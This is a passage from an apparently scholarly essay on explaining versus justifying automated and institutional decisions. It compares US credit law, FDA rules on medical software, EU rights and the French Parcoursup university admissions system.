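Their argument about better decisions depends on a machine having replaced the human decision-maker. But people still choose what data a model uses, and a duty to disclose can influence that choice. A bank that would have to tell Lucie it refused her because she follows fans of French film would probably remove that input first. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that disclosure may affect designers this way, but expect the effect to be small. Their argument about contesting decisions is strong when the explanation is a raw chart, but weaker when it is a true counterfactual in plain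 language, which an applicant can understand without technical training.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American law requires something simpler of lenders than EU law does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her its reasons or tell her that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and to be specific. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the necessary score or meet its internal standards.

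Regulation B requires a faithful explanation from the lender but not a justification. Its official commentary says that the reasons given must be factors the lender actually considered. If the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a car loan, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently.

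For scoring systems, the commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose she scores 40 points and needs 60:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Payment history | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Years at address | 5 | 8 | 12 |

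She loses the most points on payment history, 15, when compared with people who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, she loses the most on income, 18 points versus 17 for payment history. The lender could truthfully list either factor first, so even a readable points score doesn't have a single correct list of reasons.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that having a model too opaque to provide them is no defence. A circular only states how the Bureau interprets the law, and the Bureau can withdraw one, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circular.

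American law is less strict about some kinds of score. Górski cites the Wisconsin case of *Loomis* (2016), in which the court accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score because the decision had a separate rationale. This is closer to what defenders of justification propose than the rule for lenders, who can't replace their actual reasons for refusing a loan with better ones.

### When evidence of performance comes first

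The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices, and makers mainly have to show that their products are safe and work. For a new high-risk device, the maker must provide reasonable assurance of both. Many other products reach the market through a comparison with a device already on sale. Neither route generally requires the maker to explain how a neural network reached a particular patient's result. A hospital's trial results or a test on new patients would therefore count for more than a heatmap.

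Explanation matters more in deciding whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a doctor's decisions is not a device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must let the doctor independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. If she has to take the recommendations on trust, the developer may need to give the FDA evidence for the software. A program that reads mammograms is a device however well its results are explained, because it analyses images.

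The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The doctor must still be able to review the basis of the advice.

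None of this gives a patient a right to learn how the software works. Her right to an explanation comes mainly from the rules on informed consent, which require a doctor to explain a procedure before the patient agrees to it. The doctor can meet that duty by discussing risks and alternatives, without describing the software's calculations.

| Rule | Who can use it | What the organisation must provide | Is good performance enough instead? |
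|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Someone subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing | A comprehensible explanation, and a review if she asks | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
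| US credit law | A refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | No |
| FDA device rules | The FDA, on behalf of patients generally | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Largely, since this is most of what the maker must show |

### University admissions in France

Students applying through the French university admissions system could learn a lot about an algorithm and still not find out why a university had rejected them. Tajouri and colleagues use this case to show how an institution can offer explanations without justifying its decisions.

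French universities were traditionally open to everyone who finished school with the *baccalauréat*. From 2009, a national platform called APB assigned places using students' ranked choices. Subjects such as medicine, law and psychology had too many candidates of equal merit, so universities often chose between them by lottery. In December 2017 France's highest administrative court found that the lottery had no legal basis, and the government replaced APB with Parcoursup in 2018.

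Parcoursup matches students with courses using what Tajouri and colleagues identify as the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which pairs two groups so that no student and course would both prefer each other to the match they got. The algorithm requires a ranking of candidates for each course, and universities decide for themselves how to produce it. Some rank candidates by hand and others use local algorithms, and the criteria can differ between departments of the same university. A 2020 parliamentary report noted that applicants found this opaque.

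Rejected candidates very often got a standard message, sometimes produced by a local algorithm. They could appeal to the regional education authority, which received about 23,000 appeals in 2018 and 23,400 in 2023. They could also write to the course or the university, and one department might get between 500 and 1,000 such requests a year. Universities could answer with replies their legal and academic staff had prepared in advance.

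The ministry explained the system by providing technical help with the platform and presenting the new algorithm as fairer and more advanced than the old one. The algorithm's designers maintained that it complied with the law. These claims may have been true, but they did not address what rejected applicants usually asked. Many believed that good students deserved places on the courses they chose, and wanted to know why their records had not been enough. An account of how the platform matched people with places could not explain why a psychology department had ranked one applicant below another.

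Tajouri and colleagues think a convincing justification would have required an exchange in which the university gave its reasons and the applicant could answer them. Applicants wanted to speak to the people who ran the courses, but those people lacked the time and staff to reply properly. The head of one psychology department admitted being uncomfortable relying on grades instead of motivation, but said it was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams".

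This evidence comes largely from a book about people who contested their results, so it probably overstates how dissatisfied applicants were in general. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair. Better reasons would not have created more places, so some good candidates would still have lost out.

The 2018 law that introduced Parcoursup already lets rejected applicants ask for the criteria and academic reasons that justify the decision, but they may still receive a form letter. The EU rights might not help them much either. If staff ranked the applications by hand, there was no automated decision for the GDPR to cover, and no AI system whose role a university could explain under Article 86.

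Admission to master's courses, which uses a separate platform, shows a more serious problem. According to the book, the rules forbid selection by grades, but the director of one law course said that grades decided admission in practice. The platform recorded rejected candidates as having a "satisfactory level" and successful ones as "excellent". One student with a very respectable record was rejected from a course in notarial law, which trains lawyers who certify documents such as property sales. She felt that the university had ignored her internships in the profession.

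A label such as "satisfactory" would hardly count as a specific reason under American credit law. If the university had chosen by grades and had to state its actual reasons, it would have to admit that it had broken the rules. A duty to give an acceptable justification would be easier to evade, because the university could praise the successful candidates' career plans without having compared them with hers.
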